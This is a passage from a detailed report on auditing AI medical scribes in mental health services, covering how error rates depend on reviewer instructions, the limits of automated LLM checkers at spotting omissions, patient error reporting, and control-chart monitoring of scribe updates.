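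|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, strict, with a third to settle splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Depending on the instruction, an audit of the same notes could find errors in about a quarter of them or in nearly all of them. Switching to another model with the same strict instruction also doubled the share of notes judged faulty. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 made little difference, so an institution would still need to choose a standard even with a more elaborate review process.

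Neither rate is simply the true one. Two clinicians checked 33 of the accepted findings and upheld 32. They also checked 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers had considered important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine. This suggests the clinicians' standard was closer to the lenient one, although they may just have tended to agree with anything that had been flagged.

The consultations covered British general practice and American outpatient care, so the error rates are weak evidence about psychiatric notes. The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds AI evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in persuading buyers that evaluation matters. They didn't use the company's commercial products to measure the errors, and they published their instructions and findings so that others can repeat the work. Their main result is how much the error count changes with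 different views of what counts as an error, so it doesn't depend on trusting the researchers' own view.

### Comparing one audit with another

The share of a scribe's errors that are omissions varies widely across published audits. It was 54% and 83% for the two products in Biro's audit, 76% and 86% in two other studies that Fox and colleagues cite, and 23% in Fox and colleagues' own study.

The low figure doesn't show that their scribes left out less. Their strict reviewers accepted 24.6% of the possible fabrications but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. A reviewer can check an invented fact by searching the transcript, but has to decide whether a missing one was important enough to include. Real differences between products also affect the figures, since Biro's two products were 29 percentage points apart under the same reviewers.

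The omission share also depends on how many other errors the scribe makes. A scribe that makes 10 omissions and 10 other errors has an omission share of 50%. If the vendor fixes eight of the other errors, the share rises to 83%, even though the scribe still makes 10 omissions.

Reporting the share of notes with at least one omission is usually more informative. This was 15.4% in Fox and colleagues' study and 18% at UC Davis. The figures are close, but the methods differed so much that this could be a coincidence.

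A hospital comparing its own audit with a vendor's figures needs to know what instructions the vendor's reviewers followed and what they counted. It would be even better for the hospital's reviewers to assess some of the notes from the vendor's study. To compare its own audits over time, the hospital can have reviewers reassess a few old notes at each audit, without telling them which ones are old. The hospital can then tell whether the scribe has changed or the reviewers have become stricter.

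Sample size also limits these comparisons. From 115 notes, Fox and colleagues estimated a plausible range of 20.5% to 36.6% for the share with an error. They warn that an audit of this size can't distinguish two products whose error rates are 10 percentage points apart.

### Acting on the results

When an audit finds an error in a signed note, AHDI's model policy makes the clinician who wrote the note responsible for correcting it. In a mental health service, someone should also check whether the patient needs a call or a change in care. CHAI recommends a safety review and an investigation of the cause whenever a signed note contains an error that could do moderate or severe harm.

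The clinic can then look for similar errors. If the audit finds a false denial of suicidal thoughts, the clinic could search the rest of the month's notes for the same phrase and check the remaining transcripts for a question about suicide. One error in the sample might lead to dozens of corrections. The clinic could also ask the vendor to leave the field blank when nobody raises the subject, then audit again to see whether the change worked.

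Without this follow-up, an audit protects very few patients. A random audit of 2% of notes leaves the other 98% unread, and about 98% of severe errors stay in the record. Oversampling would find more of these errors, but most would remain. Reading many more notes would take a lot of reviewers' time, and only an automated checker could realistically cover them all.

Most of the benefit therefore goes to later patients, and only if the clinic or vendor changes something. If leaving the field blank prevented a quarter of the severe errors, about 25 fewer patients a month would have a seriously wrong note.

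## Can a second AI system check every note?

An automated checker can read every note, but current checkers are much better at spotting false statements than at noticing missing facts. The checker, which researchers call an LLM judge, receives the transcript, the note and instructions on what counts as an error. It returns a verdict, a score or a list of suspected errors. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review, describes a checker that rated summaries of patients' records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about 10 minutes. Its ratings agreed closely with the physicians', but it was rating overall quality rather than searching for a single error, such as a wrong line about suicide.

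### Where a checker could sit

A vendor can build the checker into the scribe, so that it corrects the draft before the clinician opens it. Maya's psychiatrist might then never see the false "Denies suicidal ideation". But the vendor decides what counts as an error, and the hospital may not know what it decided. Fox and colleagues published the instructions for a checker that their own company uses in production, which include the line "Omissions are NOT errors". A hospital told only that AI checks every note would probably assume that omissions count as errors.

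An institution can run its own checker before the clinician signs, with its own rules and a model from a different company. The vendor would have to hand over the transcript within minutes. Checking after the clinician signs is less urgent, so the institution can use slower and more expensive methods. It can also count errors across the whole month and include mistakes that clinicians introduced while editing. But an emergency doctor may already have relied on the note by then.

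### False statements and missing facts

The most detailed test of checkers is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), the companion to the audit of three scribes. Fox and colleagues needed notes with exactly one known error. They decided against using clinicians' reference notes from public collections as the answer key because all 98 they examined differed materially from the matching transcripts. Instead, they had AI models list the facts in each transcript, audit the list and repair the note to match it. They then made copies of the repaired notes and put one error in each copy, which produced 500 pairs, 298 with a fact removed and 202 with a statement added or altered. All the consultations came from general medicine.

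The researchers compared eight checker designs. These varied in whether the instructions mentioned completeness as well as accuracy, whether the checker answered yes or no or gave a score out of 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. For each design, they calculated paired discrimination:

Paired discrimination = (pairs where the faulty note scored lower + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

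Across the eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. This measure is the share of pairs in which a design scored the faulty note lower, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, one design scored the faulty note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.315, or about 0.585.

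A hospital has only one version of each note, so it needs to know what share of faulty notes the checker flags (the detection rate) and what share of sound notes it flags by mistake (the false alarm rate). In the simplest design, a GPT model checked once whether the transcript supported everything in the note. It flagged 84% of the notes with an added or altered statement and 8.9% of the sound ones. Replacing it with a Gemini model improved these figures to 93% and 2.7%.

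With the original model, no design detected omissions well enough to be usable. The two designs that looked for missing facts and answered yes or no flagged 40% to 42% of the incomplete notes, but also 32% of the complete ones. Gemini did better on single notes, where one design detected about 20% of omissions with a 2% false alarm rate. Gemini was still far better at finding false statements than omissions.

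A checker would therefore probably catch the false denial in Maya's note but probably not notice that her two "wired" days are missing. Whether it catches the denial also depends on its instructions. The production checker's instructions allow stock phrases such as "denies fevers, chills" if the clinician asked about general symptoms. For suicidal thoughts, a psychiatric service would want a stricter rule that allows a denial only if the checker can quote both the question and the answer.

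### Why asking what is missing fails

To check a false statement, a checker can search the transcript for support, but it has nothing to search for when asked whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, an earlier test outside medicine, in which models were far worse at finding deletions than insertions, even with the original and edited documents side by side. AbsenceBench suggests that a model's attention mechanism, which links pieces of text to one another, has nothing to link to where text is absent. Marking the gaps improved performance, but a checker can't do that without already knowing where they are.

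Changing the checker's instructions helped little. When Fox and colleagues deleted the line telling the production checker to ignore omissions, the share of omissions it detected fell slightly, from 16% to 13%. Telling it to report omissions raised detection to 26%, with a 12% false alarm rate. Giving one checker design more time to reason raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also got better at finding false statements, so the gap between the two remained.

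Splitting the open question into many small ones worked better. The checker first lists the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then looks for each fact in the note. For Maya, one question would be whether the note mentions two days of feeling "wired" on three hours' sleep.

The list helps more when the checker must give a separate verdict on each fact. On held-out test pairs, giving a checker the list but still asking for one overall score raised paired discrimination from 0.57 to 0.63, while requiring a verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the information, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. Complete notes averaged 95.3% coverage and incomplete ones 92.9%. A better rule is to flag any note that is missing a critical fact.

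Fox and colleagues produced two usable checkers. The single-call checker does everything in one prompt. An optimisation program wrote that prompt and, on its own, added the step of listing the facts. The multi-step checker uses separate calls to list the facts, grade their importance and look for each one.

| | Single-call checker | Multi-step checker |
|---|---|---|
| When it flags a note | Score below 10 out of 10, in at least two of three runs | Any critical fact is missing |
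| Omissions detected | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| Critical omissions detected | 58.9% | 39.7% |
| False alarm rate | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Cost per note | About 5 cents | About 45 cents |
| What the reviewer receives | A score | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation |

The multi-step checker is poor at finding false statements, since a note can include an invented symptom without leaving out any real fact. A service using it would need a second checker for accuracy.

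### What happens to 1,000 notes

At the 15.4% omission rate from the audit by Fox and colleagues, 154 of 1,000 notes would have an omission. The single-call checker would flag about 57 of those (36.9%) and about 52 of the 846 notes without an omission (6.2%).

| Among 1,000 notes | Single-call checker | Multi-step checker |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flags | 57 | 38 |
| Notes without one that it flags | 52 | 23 |
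| Notes with an omission that it misses | 97 | 116 |

Roughly half of the single-call checker's flags would be correct, compared with about 60% of the multi-step checker's. Both would miss most of the incomplete notes.

False alarms make up a larger share of the flags when errors are rarer. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 notes lack something critical. The single-call checker would find about 12 of them and wrongly flag 61 complete notes, so a reviewer would open about five complete notes for every faulty one.

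### Real notes set off more alarms

These figures come from notes with one deliberately inserted error each, and they did not hold for real scribes' output. Fox and colleagues ran both checkers on 261 notes from their audit, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which the audit had found nothing wrong. The single-call checker detected 85% of the omissions but flagged 44% of the supposedly sound notes. The multi-step checker detected 52% of the omissions and flagged 22% of the supposedly sound notes.

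At those rates, the single-call checker would flag 505 of the 1,000 notes, including 374 that appear sound. Real notes leave out more facts than the test notes did, so a threshold set on nearly perfect notes flags far too many. Some of the 374 would probably have omissions, because the audit's reviewers used a strict definition of an error.

Lowering the single-call checker's threshold to flag only scores below 8 brought detection to 32% and false alarms to 5%. The researchers chose this threshold using the same notes, so it may do less well on new ones. At the original threshold, the false alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A hospital would therefore need to set the threshold using notes from the product it uses, and probably reset it after a major update. The multi-step checker's flags were still informative, since it named the omission that the audit had verified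 in about three quarters of the 45 notes it correctly flagged.

Suki, a scribe vendor, had similar trouble. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) asked a checker one broad question, whether a note had content in the wrong section. The checker found all 126 errors that had been deliberately added to notes, but it also flagged 28 of 40 unaltered notes. Narrower questions, each about one pair of sections, produced fewer false alarms per question. But the broad question screened notes better when a flag on any one of the narrower questions counted against the note.

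Suki's check for hallucinations flagged 86% of 1,446 notes from routine use, and its check for omissions flagged 97%. Flagging nearly every note doesn't help a reviewer decide which to read first. The number of flagged problems in each note was a little more useful, since clinicians tended to rate notes with more problems slightly lower.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the checks with clinicians' own labels on the 40 unaltered notes. The omission check assessed the facts one at a time, much as Fox and colleagues recommend. It flagged 79% of the facts that clinicians had marked as missing, and 56% of the facts it flagged were ones the clinicians had marked. Most of these notes had several omissions, and finding some of them is easier than deciding whether a nearly complete note lacks one, so these results aren't directly comparable with Fox's, which look much weaker.

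A checker's performance can depend heavily on the model it uses. Suki's checker found all 40 normal examination findings that the researchers had invented when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a version of the same check found none of them with either of two other models. A mental health service therefore couldn't assume that a checker would still catch invented observations after the vendor changed the model.

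### Tests on psychiatric text

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well a checker finds errors in psychiatric notes by comparing them with transcripts. The closest is *MentalHospital*, which had AI models and specialists rate simulated psychiatric encounters, including the notes, from 1 to 5. A general-purpose model gave the same rating as the specialists only 22.5% of the time and was off by an average of 0.9 points. Smaller models trained on specialists' judgments agreed with the specialists much more closely, which suggests that training on psychiatric examples could help. However, a well-written note can earn a high rating and still wrongly report that the patient denied a symptom.

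*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models as checkers of mental health chatbots' replies, and they were only 52% accurate. A reply has no transcript to compare it with, so the checker had to judge what good advice would contain, which is harder than checking whether Maya mentioned sleeping three hours a night. Human reviewers also struggled, and licensed mental health providers did worse on average than patients.

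Two other studies are more relevant to the fact-listing step. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) used AI to assess therapists from transcripts of real sessions. Models did better when they assessed one category at a time and cited evidence first. They could also run on the clinic's own computers, which would keep the transcripts private. But the recordings no longer existed, so the models had no access to tone or pacing.

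*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the more worrying result. GPT-4o and six clinicians interviewed simulated patients and then filled in the same form about them, with GPT-4o working from transcripts of its interviews. The form allowed "unclear" or "not addressed" as an answer. On topics that nobody had raised, GPT-4o gave a definite answer 57% of the time and the clinicians 28%. The study was small and GPT-4o is an old model, but a checker that did the same could be dangerous. It might list "no suicidal thoughts" as a fact from Maya's appointment, approve the false denial in her draft note and then flag a corrected note for omitting the denial.

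Requiring a quotation for every fact would make this less likely. A psychiatric service could also give the checker a fixed list of topics, like the one Gülegen and colleagues used to score the Charité reports, and have it mark each as present, absent or never discussed.

### Errors the scribe and checker share

A checker that relies on the scribe's transcript can't find errors in the transcript itself. Suppose 20 of 1,000 notes contain a false denial, and the checker catches 90% of such errors when the transcript is correct. If the note-writing model invented all 20, the checker would miss two. If ten instead came from speech recognition that turned "I have" into "I haven't", those ten notes would match the transcript and the checker would approve them. It would also miss one of the other ten, so 11 false denials would remain.

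A poor transcript can also spoil the list of facts. With their first instructions to the model, Fox and colleagues could not get an acceptable list for 19 of 57 recorded British consultations, partly because the model turned garbled speech into definite statements. Better instructions reduced the number of failures to four. Transcribing the audio again with different software could expose some errors where the two transcripts disagree.

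The scribe and the checker may also make the same mistakes if they use similar language models. If both tend to infer that a cheerful patient has no suicidal thoughts, the checker may accept the scribe's record of a denial the patient never made. A model from another company might not make the same inference, but there seem to be no measurements of how often scribes and checkers make the same mistake. Neither the scribe nor the checker has any evidence of how Maya moved or looked.

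Checkers also have trouble when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere. In 57 of the test notes, Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact and left a second mention. The single-call checker flagged four of these notes, and the multi-step checker flagged none. The remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, like the past overdose that an auditor might find only in the social history. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

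### Who acts on a flag?

The simplest arrangement is to return the flag to the clinician, who then has less to check but is still the one checking. Maya's psychiatrist would have to answer "Did you ask about suicidal thoughts?" instead of searching the whole note for mistakes. A score alone would help much less, because the psychiatrist would still have to find the problem.

A trained reviewer with the recording could settle some flags without the psychiatrist, such as the one on the false denial, but could not decide whether Maya's two "wired" days change her diagnosis. Reviewers may also disagree about which flags deserve attention. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which ten clinicians showed only fair agreement on whether a checker's flags were genuine. A physician on their own team graded ten facts that the multi-step checker had labeled critical, and at first agreed that one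 was critical, then that six were after considering the context.

The software could instead correct the draft without a person deciding on each change. But each false alarm could then add an error to an accurate note, and nobody would know to look for it.

Even good flags could make clinicians read the unflagged notes less carefully. Suppose clinicians working alone would catch a third of the 154 omissions, or about 51, as physicians did with errors in AI-drafted messages. With the single-call checker, they could correct the 57 notes it rightly flagged. If they read the other notes as carefully as before, they would also catch about 32 of the 97 it missed, for a total of about 89 corrected notes. If they stopped checking unflagged notes, the total would be 57, only six more than without the checker.

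## Would error reports and monitoring reveal problems after rollout?

Error reports can reveal what kinds of mistakes a scribe makes, but not how often it makes them. They depend on someone, often the patient, noticing an error after the clinician has signed the note. Regular audits can show whether errors are becoming more common, but a service may take a few months to detect even a doubling of the error rate.

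### From complaint to correction

Suppose Maya reads her signed note on the patient portal and finds "Denies suicidal ideation". She remembers that nobody asked her about suicidal thoughts, so she messages the clinic.

Whoever opens the message has to decide how urgent it is. This one needs a clinician the same day, more because nobody has asked Maya about suicidal thoughts yet than because of its wording. The clinic should also stop the vendor from deleting the recording and transcript, which might otherwise happen within days.

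Maya's psychiatrist then corrects the record. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes clinicians who use a scribe responsible for keeping the record correct as well as for checking the draft. But if the clinic has already sent the note to Maya's family doctor or insurer, those copies are still wrong. The clinic has to contact everyone who received the note and ask whether they acted on it. In mental health, the recipients may include people outside medicine. Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst quoted by The Markup, said that the stigma around mental health conditions can affect a patient's job, custody case, immigration case or security clearance.

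So far the report has helped only Maya. For it to help anyone else, the clinic has to pass it to the vendor, and the vendor has to find the cause, fix it and warn other customers who use the same version. Otherwise, those customers may not learn of the problem until one of their own patients complains.

*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a real case from Australia. Rebecca Green read a letter from her urologist to her family doctor, which stated that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and suggested that this could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green had never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that the letter could affect her case.

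The urologist apologised and corrected the letter but couldn't work out exactly how the claim had got into it. She said she would review how her clinic used AI, but didn't answer a broadcaster's questions about what had changed. The complaint got Green's record corrected, but it didn't establish whether the same thing could happen to another patient.

### What a report should contain

A useful report contains enough detail for the clinic to correct the note and for the vendor to find the cause.

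| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The wrong or missing statement, and what the reporter believes is correct | Correcting the note and searching others for the same wording |
| Date of the appointment and who was present | Finding the recording, and spotting problems with relatives or interpreters |
| Product, version and template | Linking the error to an update or setting |
| The draft and the signed note | Showing whether the scribe or the clinician introduced the error |
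| The recording and transcript, or the date of their deletion | Telling a mishearing from an invention |
| Who noticed the error, when and how | Interpreting the number of reports later |
| Severity and any harm | Deciding how quickly to act |
| Everyone who received the note | Sending out the correction |

Maya could fill in the first two fields, and the clinic's software should fill in as many of the others as possible, because few patients would finish a form that asked for a version number.

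These details matter because the same error can have several causes. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, 2026) gives the example of an inaccurate note that could result from the model's training data, a screen that makes errors hard to spot or a badly placed microphone. Retraining the model would not fix errors caused by the microphone's position.

The recording and transcript are probably the hardest items to obtain. A Kaiser Permanente spokesperson told The Markup's reporting partner that the health system keeps recordings for at most 14 days. If Maya read her note three weeks after a visit there, the clinic could still correct it but might be unable to tell whether the false denial came from a speech recognition error or from the note-writing model.

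Keeping recordings longer also has risks. Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic, likes being able to review transcripts when she finishes her notes at the end of a busy day. But in Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*, she says she would like Kaiser to destroy the recordings once she has completed the note. One compromise would be to show patients their notes promptly, invite corrections before the deletion date, and keep a recording longer only when someone reports an error.

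### Kaiser Permanente's feedback loop

Kaiser collected feedback on an unusually large scale before it introduced its current scribe across 40 hospitals and 600 medical offices. Greene's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, a Kaiser publication, describes a 10-week pilot in early 2024. Kaiser recruited more than 1,000 physicians for the pilot, which covered 63,000 appointments. The physicians could rate each draft from one to five stars, write comments, join feedback forums and complete a more detailed survey. Two members of the quality team read more than 3,600 comments.

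Physicians rated drafts from 14% of the appointments, or about 8,800. Of those ratings, 78% were four or five stars and 7% were one or two. The 1,252 survey responses averaged 4.35 out of 5, with the lowest marks for thoroughness. A minority of users said the scribe had trouble following several speakers, left information out or made wrong assumptions, which physicians then corrected.

The quality team told the vendor about these problems during the pilot. Greene reports that the vendor made rapid improvements, but doesn't say what they were or whether the errors became less common. Kaiser also used the results to train physicians and gave each specialty its own findings.

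This was a quick way to find recurring problems, and the trouble with several speakers would matter in any psychiatric appointment that a relative attends. But like Talkspace's thumbs-up ratings, the star ratings can't reveal errors that clinicians missed, and 86% of the appointments had no rating.

Greene doesn't mention mental health visits. About two-thirds of the survey responses came from primary care, so at most part of the remaining third came from psychiatrists. Yet Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians* lists mental health, alongside emergency medicine and primary care, among the fields where physicians were most likely to use a scribe. It covers about 2.6 million appointments in Northern California between October 2023 and December 2024.

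Kaiser checked accuracy more directly in an earlier pilot in Northern California. Researchers gave 35 AI-generated transcripts an average score of 48 out of 50 and found few hallucinations. But Kaiser then switched vendors, so those scores don't apply to the product it rolled out. Adoption kept rising after the switch, which suggests physicians found the new scribe convenient but doesn't show that it was accurate.

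Feedback also depends on staff feeling free to criticise the product. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker at Kaiser, told The Markup's reporting partner that when a colleague raised concerns about AI, a supervisor replied that it was "unprofessional" to share personal beliefs on the subject at work. This is a second-hand account of one conversation, but a few such conversations could easily reduce the number of reports without improving the scribe.

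### Patients as reporters

In August 2026, Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong and that patients often noticed first. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes some of the cases. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", which reversed the result. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

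The patient is well placed to catch an error like that. "Continue Prozac" looks ordinary to a doctor signing 30 notes, but a patient who has only one note to read and has never taken Prozac will probably notice the mistake.

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) drew on 44 accounts that people chose to send in, so these cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Healthwatch England acknowledged that it is unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes. It also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults, in which nearly 90% of those who had had an appointment in the past year were unaware of anyone using a scribe. In many cases no scribe was used, but patients who don't know about one may report its errors as the doctor's, and the clinic may never connect them with the software.

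The best evidence on patients' ability to find mistakes predates AI scribes. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of patients at three US health systems that had taken part in OpenNotes, a project that lets patients read their clinicians' notes. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note, 21% had found something they thought was a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. About half of the mistakes that patients called very serious involved diagnoses or medical history.

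One patient complained, "I'm not asked certain questions, and the notes show answers". Evidently, clinicians can record a denial the patient never made even when they don't use AI. A clinic should therefore count such complaints before it introduces an AI scribe, so that it doesn't later blame the software for all of them.

Some patients are much more likely to report errors than others. In Bell's survey, people who had read at least four notes were about three times as likely to report a serious mistake as those who had read one. People with no education beyond high school were 43% less likely to report one than those with a four-year degree, and people who spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely than English speakers. The groups that reported less didn't necessarily have fewer mistakes in their notes. An AI scribe could make more mistakes in their notes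 if it has trouble with their accents or with an interpreter, so the patients whose speech it handles worst could report the fewest errors. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that AI-written notes didn't match what they had meant to say.

Patients will also miss some errors in their own notes. Maya would recognise that the panic attacks in her note were her mother's, but she might not notice that her two "wired" days are missing, because she has no particular reason to think they matter.

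### When a psychiatric patient disputes the note

In a survey of users of Sweden's national patient portal, mental health patients reported more errors in their records than other patients did (Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues, 2023, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*).

| | Mental health patients (3,131) | Other patients (9,203) |
|---|---|---|
| Found an error | 51% | 36% |
| Found an omission | 35% | 26% |
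| Felt offended by something in the record | 38% | 18% |

The mental health patients also read their records more often, which gave them more chances to find something wrong. Patients with a grievance may have been more willing to answer the survey. Still, half of the mental health patients who found an error called it very important. About 41% of those who found a problem did nothing to correct it, compared with 42% of other patients who found one.

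Some patients can't check their notes for errors because they aren't allowed to read them. When Bärkås and colleagues wrote, 17 of Sweden's 21 regions let patients read their mental health notes online, and the US law that gives patients access to their records excludes psychotherapy notes. The researchers also cite studies in which clinicians left information out of the record because patients might read it, or kept a separate "shadow record". Errors in a withheld note can still mislead other clinicians, so a service that withholds notes needs staff to check more of them.

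Finding an error can itself cause distress. Green was in tears over the mushrooms. A health professional who found a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary told Healthwatch England that it was "very traumatising" to receive the diagnosis and then hear that it was a typo. Someone already in crisis could take it much harder. A mental health service should probably give patients a named person to call about errors, because an online form can't detect distress in the person filling it in.

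*Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* points out that some reports will be disagreements between the patient and the clinician. These may be especially common in psychiatry, where a note often contains the clinician's judgment of what the patient believes. A psychiatrist may reasonably stand by the word "paranoid" when a patient objects to it, but if the patient objects to a statement that they accused a neighbour of poisoning them, the recording can show whether they did.

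Without a recording, staff may believe the note even when the patient disputes it. They may think that a patient with psychosis who denies making the accusation has forgotten it, or that a patient who denies using drugs is being evasive. The patient's attempt to correct the error then makes the false statement more convincing.

A clinic can reduce this risk by having someone other than the signing clinician compare the complaint with the transcript, preferably without knowing the patient's diagnosis. If no recording survives, the clinic can put the patient's account beside the disputed sentence so that later readers see both. Many conversations about disputed notes need not be hostile. In *What Patients Value About Reading Visit Notes*, patients who used a tool for commenting on their notes welcomed the chance to clear up misunderstandings, and several said they knew how easily mistakes happen.

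### Why report counts are not error rates

The number of reports depends on how many errors there are and on how many people read, notice and complain:

Reports = errors × share of notes that patients read × share of errors they notice × share they report

In the clinic imagined earlier, 100 notes a month contain a severe error. Suppose patients read 30% of the notes, notice half of the severe errors in them, and report 60% of the ones they notice. The clinic would then receive nine reports a month (100 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6). The 60% figure is close to the share of Swedish patients who did something about a problem.

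If the clinic then encouraged patients to read their notes and readership doubled, it would receive 18 reports, even though the scribe was making no more errors. If an update halved the number of errors at the same time, the clinic would still receive nine reports and might conclude that nothing had changed.

Patient surveys don't provide an error rate either. The share of patients who had found an error in their records was 12% in *Assessment of Patients' Ability*, 18% in *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* and 51% among the Swedish mental health patients. These surveys covered different kinds of records, and patients who have read more notes have had more chances to find a mistake.

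Clinicians' recollections are similarly hard to convert into an error rate. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* describes an August 2025 survey of British GPs, in which 45 of the 141 who used a scribe (32%) reported errors "often" or "always". The survey didn't measure the share of notes with errors, and the GPs could report only errors they had noticed. It is more useful for showing which consultations' notes to check, since users reported errors most frequently when several people were present.

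A single report shows that an error can happen, and three reports of the same invented phrase would be a good reason to search every note for it. A month with no reports is much harder to interpret, because the scribe may have made no serious errors, or no patient may have read their notes.

### What edit rates can show

A vendor may never see a patient's complaint, but its software can measure how much clinicians edit its drafts. Biro notes that vendors often rely on indirect signals, such as how much clinicians use the product, because they have little access to a hospital's own data. Edit rates appeal for the same reason, and the software can calculate them for every note with almost no extra work.

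Clinicians may leave a draft unedited because it is good or because they didn't read it. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an Australian outpatient trial in which one doctor couldn't remember whether something in a draft had happened and trusted what the scribe had written. That sentence would count as needing no correction in an edit rate. Another doctor said that "busy doctors don't check things" and worried that people would stop checking once they got used to the scribe.

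The same trial shows how easily readers can misunderstand an edit rate. The researchers compared 21 drafts with the final notes and found that their wording overlapped by 58% on average. The trial's summary reports this as clinicians accepting 58% of the scribe's outputs without modification. That sounds as though more than half of the notes went into the record unedited, but the average overlap could be 58% even if clinicians edited every note.

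Overlap was lower in specialties such as endocrinology, where doctors added history from earlier records that nobody had mentioned during the appointment. These additions weren't corrections of the scribe's mistakes. Psychiatrists who add their own observations would also lower the overlap, but only two of the trial's 100 clinicians worked in mental health.

Edit rates become more useful when a clinic also audits its signed notes. If clinicians make few edits, finding few remaining errors suggests that the drafts are good, while finding many suggests that clinicians are signing without checking properly. The content of the edits can also be more informative than the amount of editing. If several psychiatrists suddenly start deleting "good eye contact" in the same week, the software has probably started inserting it.

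### A monthly control chart

A control chart plots the error rate from each month's audit and shows how far it could plausibly move by chance. Suppose a service audits 200 random notes a month and has found errors in 4% of them over a long period. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above this baseline:

Upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

= 0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 200) = 0.082, or about 8.2%

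In a normal month, the service can expect to find about eight faulty notes among those it checks, and 17 or more would trigger an alarm. If the error rate doubles to 8%, it can expect to find 16, and the chance of an alarm in any one month is about 43%. The chance of at least one alarm rises to about 82% over three months, but if the service produces 5,000 notes a month, it will produce 200 more faulty notes than before in each of those months.

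The chance of detecting a doubling depends heavily on the size of the audit.

| Notes audited a month | Faulty notes expected at 4% | Faulty notes that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm in a month if the rate doubles to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 7 | 10% |
| 200 | 8 | 17 | 43% |
| 500 | 20 | 34 | 86% |

A service that can't read 500 notes could lower the limit instead. At two standard deviations, 14 faulty notes out of 200 would trigger an alarm, and the chance of detecting the doubling in any given month would rise to about 74%. False alarms would also become more frequent, roughly one every 32 months instead of one every 27 years. That seems acceptable if the service responds to an alarm by reading another hundred notes, but not if it switches off the scribe.

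The chart is even less sensitive to improvement. With 200 notes and a 4% baseline, the lower limit falls below zero, so a month with no faulty notes wouldn't count as a significant change.

### Unannounced updates and small groups

Because an update can make a scribe's notes worse, Biro recommends that health systems track versions and keep testing after launch. If the vendor doesn't announce an update, the hospital's monthly audit may understate its effect by mixing notes from before and after the change. For example, if an update in mid-June doubled the error rate from 4% to 8%, the June audit would average about 6%, which has only about a one in ten chance of triggering an alarm.

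If every note carried a version number, the auditor could compare the two halves of June directly. A vendor could make the comparison fairer by giving the update to half the clinicians first, so both versions handled similar appointments during the same weeks.

A hospital can also use software to watch for sudden changes in the drafts, such as in their length, how often they leave a field blank, or how many contain "denies suicidal ideation". If that phrase went from 40% of drafts to 70% overnight, a change in the AI would be a more likely cause than a change in how psychiatrists interview patients. The count wouldn't show which denials were false, but it covers every draft and could reveal an unannounced update within days. It would miss an update that made different mistakes at the same overall rate.

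Problems in small groups of patients are harder to detect because they barely affect the overall error rate. Suppose ten of the 200 audited notes come from appointments with an interpreter, and an update raises the error rate in that group from 4% to 20%. The auditor would expect two faulty notes from the group instead of 0.4. The overall rate would rise from 4% to 4.8%, still well below the limit.

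A separate chart for a patient group with only ten notes a month wouldn't help much, since three faulty notes could result from chance or a serious fault. The hospital could audit more notes from the group, or rerun saved test recordings that include interpreters after each update. It could also investigate every severe error in the group without waiting for a pattern. But a hospital with few such patients might still need years to collect enough notes, and sharing results with other hospitals would be much faster.

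### National reporting

To share results, services need somewhere to send them. By August 2026, services in England were using 27 different scribes, according to Stanciuc. If two hospitals each receive one complaint about the same version of a product, neither has much reason to suspect a pattern unless somebody puts the complaints together.

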